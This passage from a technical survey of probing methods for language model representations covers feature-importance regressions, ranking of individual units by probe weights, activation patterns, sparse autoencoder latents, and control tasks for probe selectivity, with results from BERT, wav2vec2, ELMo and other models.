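| Dataset | Sentences | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 522 | 9 | Which princess sang? |
| Relative clauses | 7,680 | 14 | The woman who sees the princess admires the actress. |
| Long-range agreement | 7,680 | 14 | The woman near the princesses sees the actress. |
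| Large | 3,120 | 25 | Everyone sees himself. |

Strong correlations between features remained only in the last set. The paper uses conditional permutation, and measures the fit with R² in cross-validation.

In the short sentences, the most important feature at every layer was whether the sentence was a question or a statement. The type of subject ("he" or "the boy") came second and tense third. The importance of tense peaked at layer 5, and the person of the subject ("he" or "I") mattered only from layer 7 onwards. Jalouzot and colleagues repeated the analysis on 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting weights, and these four features ranked in the same order each time.

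In the relative-clause data, the feature whose importance changed most was attachment site, meaning whether the relative clause belongs to the subject or the object of the main verb. Its importance was negligible in the early layers and grew more than a thousandfold at layer 5. The layer where the jump occurs is more informative than the ratio, which depends on how close to zero the early values happened to be. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), in a shorter paper with the same title, report the same pattern when they measure importance as the drop in Spearman correlation after ordinary shuffling.

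A linear probe could predict each of the leading features almost perfectly at every layer, so probe scores could not have ranked them. A near-perfect score is correct evidence that the information is present, and it is unsurprising in sentences generated from a few templates, though the 2025 paper treats it as a sign that decoding risks false positives. The MLEM results also show that attachment site contributes almost nothing to the distances between sentences before layer 5.

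### MLEMs on 43 models

Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024) applied MLEMs to 43 models from 10 families in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, which they have since extended to newer models. The models have between 100 million and 14 billion parameters. They include Transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, as well as state-space models and recurrent networks, which process text from left to right without attention over all earlier tokens.

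Jalouzot and colleagues used about 7,700 relative-clause sentences with 12 features. They first tried joining the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, but the distances then depended mostly on which words the sentences contained, so they used only the vector of the last token, the full stop. They used the version of the method with weights for pairs of features, and chose these weights to maximise the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances. They calculated each feature's importance on held-out sentences with five-fold cross-validation.

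The correlation was about 0.2 in the shallow and deep layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle layers. In many models, the two main syntactic features, attachment site and relative clause type, were also most important in the middle layers. Rankings from the shallow and deep layers deserve less weight because the 12 features together account for little of how those layers arrange the sentences.

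Jalouzot and colleagues compared the models' importance profiles across layers. Release date best predicted how similar two profiles were, followed by model family. The number of parameters mattered less, and the kind of network mattered little. For example, the type of relative clause was the most important feature both at layer 14 of Pythia 6.9B and at layer 21 of Mamba 790M, a much smaller state-space model. The feature had low importance at layer 16 of Qwen3 4B, which is closer to Pythia in size and design.

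Jalouzot and colleagues left out one Pythia model partly because its importance profile did not match those of neighbouring Pythia models. They suspected a damaged file or failed training. They may be right, but removing a model for being unlike its family makes families look more uniform. The study's sentences come from a single set of templates, so the order of features might differ in ordinary text.

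### The Encoding Probe

In *Beyond Decodability* (May 2026), Shen, Bentum and colleagues take the other approach to removing a feature, which is to refit the regression without it. Their Encoding Probe is a ridge regression that predicts a model's activations from several blocks of features at once. They measure the unexplained variance, 1 − R², on held-out data, then remove one block, choose a new penalty, refit the regression and record how much the unexplained variance increases. That increase is the block's unique contribution, as in variance partitioning.

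The study covers BERT and versions of wav2vec2, a Transformer for speech with twelve layers and 768 units per layer. Shen and colleagues used 100 hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. From each utterance, they sampled up to 10 tokens for BERT, which gave about 180,000 examples, and up to 15 short slices of audio for wav2vec2, which gave about 230,000.

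| Block | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness |
| Phonetics | Probability of each speech sound at that moment |
| Speaker | One column per speaker |
| Syntax | Part of speech, type of dependency link, depth of the word, depth of the tree, position of the word, number of words |
| Lexicon | A static word vector with 100 numbers |

In BERT and both versions of wav2vec2 that Shen and colleagues compared, removing the lexicon block increased the unexplained variance more than removing the syntax block did. But removing the syntax block always increased it too, so they conclude that the models encode syntactic information beyond what the words alone explain. Both blocks contributed more in BERT than in the speech models, and the results for two other text models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, were similar to BERT's.

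Their conclusion depends on how well the lexicon block captures the words. In a separate test, a linear classifier predicted a word's part of speech from the static vectors with only 62.8% accuracy, although most words nearly always have the same part of speech. The part-of-speech labels therefore contain information about the word that the regression cannot extract from the vectors. Some of syntax's unique contribution could come from word identity that the lexicon block misses, just as noise in the depth labels causes some of depth's effect to be attributed to length. A block with one column for each word type would be a stricter control.

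The syntax block also includes the word's position in the sentence. BERT adds a vector for each token's position to its input, so position helps predict BERT's activations whether or not the model represents any grammar. Removing position separately from the other syntactic features would show how much of the block's contribution comes from position.

### Speaker identity and speech sounds

The speech experiments show that a feature can have a higher probe score than another but contribute less to the activations. In the basic version of wav2vec2, ordinary linear probes reached 94.5% accuracy for speaker identity and 70.3% for speech sounds, each at its best layer and with every class weighted equally. But removing the phonetics block increased the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker block did. The same was true of acoustics, at every layer.

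Shen and colleagues also trained a version of wav2vec2 to identify speakers. In its last four layers, the full set of features explained most of the variance, but without the speaker block the remaining features explained almost none. The phonetics and acoustics blocks contributed almost nothing. A linear probe could still predict the speech sounds from these layers more accurately than the majority-class baseline.

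In the basic and speaker-trained models, they also shuffled each block instead of removing it, to check that the results did not come from using fewer columns. Shuffling gave nearly the same results as refitting. The two methods differed by a factor of 5.6 in the invented example of length and depth, but those features had a correlation of 0.80. Speaker identity was hard to predict from the other two blocks. A linear classifier that used both was right 7.1% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for always guessing the most common speaker.

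The number of columns in a block also affects its measured contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, to match the acoustics block, the lexicon's contribution to the basic speech model fell to about 57% of its original size. With 10 numbers, it fell to about 29%. A large block may therefore rank first partly because it describes its subject in more detail. For this reason, Shen and colleagues trust comparisons of the same block across models more than the order of different blocks within one model.

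### What an encoding regression cannot show

A joint regression controls only for the features the researcher includes. If a layer encodes word frequency but the regression omits it, the slopes of features that correlate with frequency, such as word length, will include some of its effect. Adding more features reduces this risk but makes the slopes less certain, since more features will correlate with one another.

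The regressions in these studies also assume simple relationships, so a linear encoding regression can miss a unit that is active for trees of medium depth and inactive for shallow and deep ones. The slope for depth could be close to zero even if depth fully determined the unit's activity. A researcher can replace depth with one column per level, but depth then has more columns than the other features, which can by itself raise its rank.

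A feature's share of the variance also differs from its importance to the model. Jalouzot and colleagues acknowledge that a small, specialised mechanism could compute a feature perfectly and still contribute little to the distances in a whole layer. Conversely, the extreme units that Timkey and van Schijndel studied dominated comparisons between vectors but mattered little to the models' predictions. Shen and colleagues likewise say their probe is observational and cannot establish what role a feature plays in the model's computations.

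## Finding the units and directions that carry a feature

Ranking features treats a representation as a whole. To locate a single feature, such as tense, within it, a researcher can look for individual units whose values vary with the feature, or for directions, which are weighted combinations of units.

### Ranking units by their weights

A linear probe has a weight for every unit, and a common method ranks the units by the size of these weights. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, introduced it for translation systems and language models of the generation before Transformers. It has four steps:

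1. Train a logistic regression on the activations of labelled words, with a penalty called the elastic net.
2. For each label, sort the units by absolute weight and select the top ones until they account for a small percentage of that label's total absolute weight.
3. Raise the percentage step by step to 100, and add each unit to the ranking when a label first selects it.
4. Test the ranking by keeping only the top or bottom units. Either set all the other activations to zero and reuse the same probe, or train a new probe on the units that remain.

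The elastic net adds two penalties to the logistic regression loss:

−Σ log p(zᵢ | hᵢ) + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂‖W‖²

Here ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This term pushes many weights to zero, which helps pick out individual units. The squared term, also used in ridge regression, spreads weight across correlated units. Dalvi and colleagues set both constants to 0.00001.

If a tag's absolute weights on four units are 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first unit accounts for 50% of the total and the first two account for 80%. The weights are comparable only if the units have similar scales, which is another reason to standardise.

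The table gives the probe's accuracy for English parts of speech in a translation system with 2,000 units. The probe scored 93.5% with all the units.

| Units kept | Others set to zero: top | Bottom | New probe: top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| 15% | 78.3 | 17.9 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

Setting activations to zero makes the ranking look much better than retraining does. With 10% of the units, the gap between top and bottom is 54 points with zeroing and 8.5 points with retraining. The zeroing test is nearly circular, because a probe's output depends mostly on the units with large weights, whatever they contain. The retrained probes show that even the bottom 200 units contain a lot of information about parts of speech. Much of this information may be about word identity, since giving each word its most frequent tag scores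 91.6%, more than the retrained probe scores on the top 20% of units.

Some units were easy to interpret. For one unit, nine of the ten words that activated it most strongly were names of months, and the tenth was "presidential". Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many units made up the top 25% of a label's total weight. The count was several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives, but only a couple for months.

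### The smallest sufficient set

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues applied the method to BERT and three other models. For each word, they joined the outputs of BERT's lookup table and twelve layers into one vector of 9,984 units. They then retrained the probe on more and more of the top units until its accuracy was within half a point of its accuracy with all units.

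| Task, BERT | Accuracy, all units | Units selected | Accuracy, selected units | Selectivity, all units | Selectivity, selected units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0 | 400 | 95.9 | 14.5 | 31.7 |
| Semantic tags (such as "location") | 92.1 | 400 | 92.1 | 5.8 | 27.2 |
| Chunking (where phrases begin and end) | 95.0 | 1,000 | 95.0 | 16.3 | 29.2 |
| CCG tags (detailed syntactic roles) | 92.2 | 1,500 | 92.4 | 7.3 | 15.1 |

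Durrani and colleagues conclude that syntax takes up more units than word-level properties. Part of the difference may arise because there are many more CCG tags than parts of speech. They also take the higher selectivity as evidence that the selection works. But a probe with 400 inputs has fewer weights for memorising words, so selectivity would probably also rise for a random set of 400 units, a comparison they do not report.

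Durrani and colleagues compared top and random units by setting the rest to zero. When they kept 20% of BERT's units, the part-of-speech probe scored 90.2% with the top units, 28.5% with random ones and 16.9% with the bottom ones. For CCG tags, the top units scored 75.1% and random ones 71.1%, so the ranking was barely better than chance. They chose λ₁ and λ₂ with an automatic search that rewarded a large gap between top and bottom units, so that gap is weak evidence for the method.

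More than one small set of units may be enough to predict a feature. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) reports part-of-speech accuracies of 96.0% with the top 5% of BERT's units and 94.9% with the bottom 5%. BERT therefore encodes part of speech redundantly, and it is misleading to call the top 5% "the units that encode part of speech".

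Fine-tuning reduced this redundancy in some models. After training on sentiment classification, the bottom 5% still scored 94.2% in BERT, but only 60.4% in RoBERTa and 35.2% in XLNet. The top 5% scored at least 95% in all three.

### Why a large weight can be misleading

A unit can have a large weight even if it contains nothing about the feature. Suppose that one unit contains a signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise:

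x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The best probe computes x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise and leaves the signal. In the following invented example, the signal is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones.

| Noun | Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plural) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B (plural) | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| C (singular) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| D (singular) | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

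The weights are 1 and −1, so ranking by absolute weight places the two units equally. Yet x₂ averages zero for both plural and singular nouns, and a probe using only x₂ could do no better than guess. Standardising the units does not help, because the weights become 2.24 and −2, which are still similar in size.

Adding x₂ still improves prediction, raising R² from 0.20 for a regression on x₁ alone to 1. A researcher who wants the best small set of inputs for a probe should therefore keep x₂, but one who wants to know which units change with grammatical number should not count it among them.

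A unit can also carry a feature and still get a small weight. If ten units contain identical copies of a feature, a ridge probe gives each of them about a tenth of the weight it would give a single copy. A probe with a penalty on absolute weights can put all the weight on one copy and none on the other nine.

### From weights to activation patterns

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues, who were working on brain recordings, published a formula that converts a linear probe's weights into an activation pattern. The pattern shows how much each unit changes when the probe's prediction changes:

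a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Here w is the weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The diagonal of Σ contains each unit's variance, and the other entries are the covariances between units. The denominator is the variance of the probe's predictions. For a probe with several outputs, the formula becomes A = ΣWᵀΣ_ẑ⁻¹, where Σ_ẑ is the covariance matrix of the predictions.

In the example, x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 4 and their covariance is 4. The entries of Σw are therefore

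x₁: 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

x₂: 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The variance of the predictions is 1, so the activation pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ changes with the signal.

Each entry of the pattern is the slope of an encoding regression that predicts one unit from the probe's output. If the probe is an ordinary least-squares regression, its errors on the training data are uncorrelated with every unit. Each unit then has the same covariance with the predictions as with the true labels, so the pattern ranks the units exactly as their encoding slopes on the labels would. For a feature with two labels, a researcher can therefore get the same ranking without training a probe, by subtracting each unit's average activation for one label from its average for the other. For ridge and logistic regression, the rankings match only approximately.

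Activation patterns do not remove confounds. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees in ordinary text, so a unit whose activation depends only on sentence length will still have a large entry in the pattern for tree depth.

### Probe quality and ranking quality

A high score on the top units can come from a good ranking or from a good probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two by using one method's probe with another method's ranking. They compared three rankings:

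- Linear ranks each unit by its average absolute weight across labels in an elastic-net probe. This differs from Dalvi and colleagues' procedure, which gives every label an equal share of the top places even if one label depends on ten units and another on two.
- Gaussian comes from a 2020 paper by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. Its probe assumes that the activations for each label follow a normal distribution. It first selects the unit that gives the best performance alone, and then repeatedly adds the unit that helps most.
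- Probeless needs no probe. It calculates a unit's average activation for each label and adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of labels.

With two labels, Probeless is the difference of averages described above. With more labels it extends the same idea.

Antverg and Belinkov tested nine languages and 13 properties of word forms, such as tense and gender, at layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. Not every language has every property, so this gave 156 combinations. For each one, they trained the Linear and Gaussian probes on up to 150 units from each ranking, from the same rankings in reverse, and from a random ranking.

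In almost half of the combinations, as expected, every ranking did better than random and every reversed ranking did worse. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of units. In some, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or even reversed rankings than the Linear probe was with its own top units. In others, the Gaussian probe failed, sometimes scoring below the majority-class baseline, and the Linear probe was more accurate even with a reversed ranking. Testing each ranking only with its own probe would have made it easy to mistake the probe's accuracy for the quality of the ranking.

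The Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the Linear probe with six of the seven rankings when it had 10 units, and with five of the seven when it had 50 or 150. However, its selectivity was lower beyond a certain number of units, so part of its advantage came from memorising words. When it failed, few or no informative units followed a normal distribution.

The results differ when the rankings are compared using the same probe. The Linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of units, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually came third. This would be expected because Probeless considers each unit separately, so it misses units that only cancel noise and can choose many units that duplicate each other.

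The Probeless ranking was the most consistent across languages. At layer 7, 70 of its top 100 units for singular and plural in Spanish were also in its top 100 for French, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian ranking rarely showed such overlap.

### Changing the top-ranked units

Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the units that each ranking selects. They moved the top units' activations towards their averages for a different label, such as past tense instead of present, and let the model continue from there. They then counted how often it predicted a different form of the same word, such as "made" instead of "makes".

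For Spanish gender at layer 2, changing the 50 units ranked highest by Probeless had this effect in 37% of predictions. The total error rate was 49%, so some of the changes also damaged other information. Setting the same 50 units to zero caused almost no errors.

They ran the test for eight combinations of language and property, at three layers each. At the point where changing more units stopped helping, Probeless had a higher success rate than Linear in 19 of the 24 cases in multilingual BERT. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Probeless had the higher rate in 11 cases and Linear in 8, and 5 were tied. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select units that the model uses, although it does worse in probing.

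However, the comparison favours Probeless. The intervention shifts each unit in proportion to the difference between its average values for the two labels, and Probeless selects the units with the largest differences. For a given number of units, shifting those selected by Probeless therefore tends to change the representation most. A fairer test would keep the total size of the change the same for every ranking.

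### Minimal pairs and single units

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, looked for informative units with minimal pairs, such as "The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly". They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to generate 1,000 pairs for each of nine properties, and added a control set of unrelated sentences. They averaged the token vectors from the last layer of BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, and combined three measures for each unit:

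- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test measures how consistently a unit is higher in one sentence of the pair than in the other.
- Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation, sorted into ten bins, reveals about which of the two sentences it came from.
- Recursive feature elimination repeatedly trains a logistic regression and drops the units with the smallest weights until 20 remain.

Karwa and Singh scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average, with a weight of 0.6 for the Wilcoxon test and 0.2 for each of the others. Since the last measure uses a probe's weights, units that only cancel noise can score highly on it. The other two measures are calculated separately for each unit.

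For most properties, fewer than 12 of BERT's 768 units were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy obtained with all of them. Factuality ("The car is red" versus "The car could be red") needed four. Definiteness ("The bird flew away" versus "A bird flew away") needed 25, and the 100 lowest-ranked units gave 54% accuracy, close to guessing.

These results show that a few units are enough to predict a property, but they don't show that those units are specific to it. The top 25 units for intensifiers such as "surprisingly" predicted definiteness with 84% accuracy, compared with about 90% for definiteness's own top 25. Karwa and Singh do not report the accuracy of 25 random units, which would show how much the ranking contributes. The properties are also narrow: negation always adds "not", and definiteness replaces "the" with "a", so a unit could rank highly by responding to a single word.

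The combined score can't be used to compare properties either, although Karwa and Singh use it to describe some as more strongly encoded than others. They appear to have scaled each measure separately for each property. If so, for each measure that varies, at least one unit always scores 1. In the control set, the Wilcoxon test showed no differences between units, so the highest possible score was 0.40. The top unit scored 0.37, even though the two sentences in each pair were unrelated.

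The synonym pairs show why generated data needs caution. The two sentences in each pair had no meaningful order, so a probe should have been unable to tell which came first. But a probe on BERT's top units was right 70% of the time, perhaps because Gemini tended to write the more common word first.

### Directions and subspaces

A feature may depend on a combination of units rather than a single unit. A direction is one such combination, and a subspace is the set of all vectors that a few directions can form. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, measured how many directions a probe needs to predict a feature. Their probe multiplies the representation by a matrix with d rows, which reduces it to d numbers, and passes these numbers to a nonlinear classifier. They trained the matrix and the classifier together for each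 d from 1 to 32 and for some larger values, and recorded the smallest d that gave an accuracy within five points of the best.

The table gives their results for part of speech in BERT, with 45 tags, and for the matching control task.

| Layer | Part of speech: directions | Accuracy (%) | Control task: directions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 4 | 81 | 26 | 77 |
| 1 | 5 | 84 | 128 | 80 |
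| 4 | 6 | 88 | 128 | 80 |
| 8 | 7 | 88 | 256 | 75 |
| 12 | 10 | 85 | 256 | 68 |

Five or six directions were also enough to predict the type of grammatical link between two words, such as subject or object. Predicting which word another word depends on took 13 to 20. A limit stricter than five points would raise these numbers. They also depend on the nonlinear classifier, which can separate many tags in a small space. In the first layer of ELMo, an older recurrent model, a linear probe scored 97% with the full representation and 94% when limited to five directions.

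In many layers, the subspace for all parts of speech contained another, with roughly half as many directions, that could distinguish verb forms. The same was true of nouns in some layers, but not in BERT's lookup table or layers 1 and 4.

Hernandez and Andreas then tested whether a subspace depends on only a few units. They took a probe with ten directions and removed units from its input one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal reduced its performance least. For part of speech, they could reduce the 768 units to 512 without a significant loss in performance, but in every layer the probe needed more than half of the units. They conclude that the information is mostly spread across units.

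By contrast, Durrani and colleagues found that 400 of the 9,984 units in all layers were enough for their part-of-speech probe, but they used a penalty that favours few units and retrained the probe after selecting them. Hernandez and Andreas did neither, so their test shows how many units one particular probe relied on. As they acknowledge, smaller sets may exist.

### Rotating the axes

Units are the axes along which the computer stores a representation, and a ranking of units depends on these axes. Rotating them changes every activation but keeps all the information. In the example with the noise, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces x₁ and x₂ with

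u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

| Axes | Weights | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| u, v | 1.41, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |

Before the rotation, the two units have weights of equal size, and only x₁ has a nonzero entry in the activation pattern. After the rotation, u has all the weight, and the two units have equal entries in the pattern. The rotation changes both rankings of the units, but the probe still predicts the signal perfectly.

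Rotating the representations doesn't change the best accuracy a linear probe can reach. If Q is a rotation matrix, a probe with weights Qw gives the same output on the rotated vector Qh as a probe with weights w gives on h, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. The ridge penalty doesn't change either, since rotation preserves the length of the weight vector. The sum of absolute weights can change, for example from 2 to 1.41 when weights of (1, 1) are rotated onto a single axis. Elastic-net penalizes this sum, so an elastic-net probe trained on the rotated vectors can give different predictions.

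In principle, a programmer could rotate all the vectors that a layer outputs and build the reverse rotation into the next layer. The model's predictions would stay the same, but the ranking of the units in that layer's output would change. Directions avoid this problem because they rotate along with the representation.

The axes of trained models are not interchangeable. Timkey and van Schijndel found one XLNet unit with an average activation of 180, which a random rotation would spread across all 768 units at about 6.5 each. Training gives some individual units a special role, so it is reasonable to examine them, but a feature need not line up with any of them.

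### Sparse autoencoder features as probe inputs

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a new set of directions from the activations, without any linguistic labels. It converts each representation h into a longer vector f, and then tries to reconstruct h from it:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training keeps ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of f at or near zero, so the model's representation is approximately a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call the entries of f "features" or "latents". "Latents" is clearer here because an entry may not match a linguistic feature.

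A probe can use f as its input instead of h. Ideally, one latent will follow a feature such as tense, even if tense is spread across hundreds of units. The researcher can rank latents by how much their averages differ between two labels, then train a probe on the top few. The autoencoder's directions depend much less on the model's axes, since it can learn the same directions after a rotation. But latents can duplicate one another or follow a confound, so the problems with weights remain.

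*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, tests whether sparse autoencoder latents improve probes when data are scarce, classes are unbalanced, labels are noisy or the test texts differ from the training texts. Probes on latents outperformed ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probing methods did not consistently improve results.

The autoencoder computes latents from h and loses some information whenever the reconstruction is imperfect, so latents could only have helped a probe by making the feature easier to learn. A researcher who already has labels for a feature therefore has little reason to expect a probe trained on latents to be more accurate than one trained on the original representation.

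## Control tasks and the choice of probe capacity

A probe with a high score may have learned the task from its own training examples, for instance by memorising which words are usually nouns. Limiting the probe's capacity, meaning the range of functions it can fit, makes this harder. But a limited probe may miss information that the vectors contain, so researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be.

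### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For part of speech, it works as follows:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. For each word type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, using the tags' frequencies in the real data as probabilities.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
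4. Train a probe of the same type, with the same settings, to predict the random tags from the same vectors.
5. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. If it predicts them poorly, memorisation is unlikely to explain a high score on the real tags.

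Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, using 39,832 training sentences. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 values | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 values each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
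| One hidden layer, 10 values | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 values each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The probes perform almost equally well on the real tags but differ on the random ones. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal, probably because a few common words make up much of any text and dominate its training.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to this ability. With ELMo's 1,024 units, the linear probe limited to 10 directions has 10,735 parameters and the nonlinear probe with 10 hidden values has 10,745. The nonlinear one is 16.6 points better at memorising random tags and only 0.2 points better on the real ones. (One passage of the paper gives the small nonlinear probes 45 hidden values instead of 10, which would make the comparison less clean.)

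Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training, was then the most popular way to restrict a probe, but a dropout rate of 0.4 lowered the selectivity of the probe with one large hidden layer from 4.5 to 4.1. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a suitable penalty on the weights all raised selectivity with little loss of part-of-speech accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for predicting which word another word depends on. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules, which attached the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random rules, so its selectivity was slightly negative. The simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% and 82.4%. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer the less selective probe for this task, because a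 bilinear probe seems unable to extract some information about syntax trees.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may therefore be more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to recognise from that layer.

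### Shared words and shuffled labels

Memorising a word's tag helps only if the word occurs again in the test data. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test tokens whose word type also occurs in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 96% of the test tokens are words that occur in training and that guessing is correct 13% of the time. The maximum is then 96% + 0.13 × 4%, or about 96.5%.

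If the researcher splits the data so that no word type appears in both the training and test sets, even a probe with unlimited memory scores at chance on the control task. Every probe that succeeds on the linguistic task then looks selective. The control task adds nothing here because the split already prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising words.

A control task differs from label permutation, which shuffles the real labels over the examples. The following invented data show both.

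| Word in its sentence | Real tag | Control task | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| they *run* daily | verb | noun | noun |
| a long *run* | noun | noun | verb |
| the *dog* barks | noun | verb | verb |
| a *dog* slept | noun | verb | noun |
| we *sleep* late | verb | noun | noun |
| they *sleep* here | verb | noun | verb |

In the control task, a probe that recognises "dog" can learn to answer "verb" because the word has the same label at every occurrence. Shuffled labels change from one occurrence to the next, so even a probe that memorises words perfectly scores close to the majority-class score. Shuffling therefore shows how high a score chance alone can produce, but not whether the real score comes from memorised words.

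To use permutation as a significance test, the researcher shuffles the labels m times, retrains the probe each time, and counts the number of shuffled scores, k, that equal or exceed the real one. The p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1), so the smallest possible p-value is 1/11 (about 0.09) with ten permutations and 0.001 with 999.

The shuffling should preserve any structure that the probe is not testing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains probes to follow a changing state through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control gives each sequence all the labels from another sequence, in order, so the labels still depend on position as before. In one task, a probe using only position could reach 17.71% accuracy. The average control accuracy stayed between 17.47% and 17.88%, while the real probe on a Transformer reached 93.83%.

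*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts both kinds of control to a different confound, the position of a hidden state in a chain of reasoning. It trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from the chain will succeed when researchers patch it into the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang's gives all occurrences of a word the same tag. This measures how well the probe could do using position alone.

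The other control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, to test whether the probe can separate successes from failures at the same position. The study scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The same idea works for sentence length. The researcher sorts sentences into narrow length bands and shuffles labels only within each band. Sentences in one band still differ a little in length, and Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, notes that such a test is approximate because its validity depends on how the researcher draws the bands.

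### Control tasks for continuous features

For a continuous feature, the control label is a random number. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) probed two Pythia models at 19 points during training. Five of the 12 features were continuous, including the logarithms of a word's frequency and of its probability given the previous word.

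For the frequency control, Wang and colleagues drew one value for each word type from the real values in the corpus and used it for every occurrence of that word. When a feature depended on two or three consecutive words, they gave each distinct pair or triple its own value. They defined selectivity as the held-out R² on the real values minus the held-out R² on the random ones.

Drawing the control labels from the real values gives the two sets of labels a similar mean and variance, so their R² values are comparable. The match is only approximate, because assigning one extreme value to a word as common as "the" would noticeably change the variance. Wang and colleagues repeated every real and control task with three random seeds, which reduces the effect of an unlucky draw.

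The meaning of selectivity depends on the feature. A probe can legitimately predict a word's overall frequency by recognising the word, so selectivity then measures how much easier it is to read frequency from the vectors than an arbitrary number assigned to the same word. Many triples of words occur only once, so few appear in both training and test data. The control R² for triples may therefore be close to zero or negative, which would inflate selectivity, as negative scores on shuffled labels did for Tikhomirova and Wulff. Reporting R² for both the feature and the control avoids this confusion.

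Researchers can build a control task of this kind for a word's depth in its parse tree by assigning one random depth to each word type. This does not work for the depth of a whole sentence, because the same sentence rarely occurs in both training and test data. Sentence features instead require permutation tests and direct tests of confounds such as length.

### The case for the most accurate probe

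Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They define the goal of probing as measuring the mutual information between the tag T and the representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the tags, the average number of bits needed to identify a tag without seeing the vector. H(T | R) is the average number still needed after seeing it. A probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct tag. In the long run, this cannot be lower than H(T | R), which we cannot calculate directly. So H(T) minus the cross-entropy on held-out data estimates a lower bound on the mutual information between tags and vectors.

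In their English data, H(T) is 3.61 bits and the best probe on multilingual BERT has a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain an estimated minimum of 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.40 bits would give a minimum of 3.21 bits, which would also be correct but less informative. Under this definition, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

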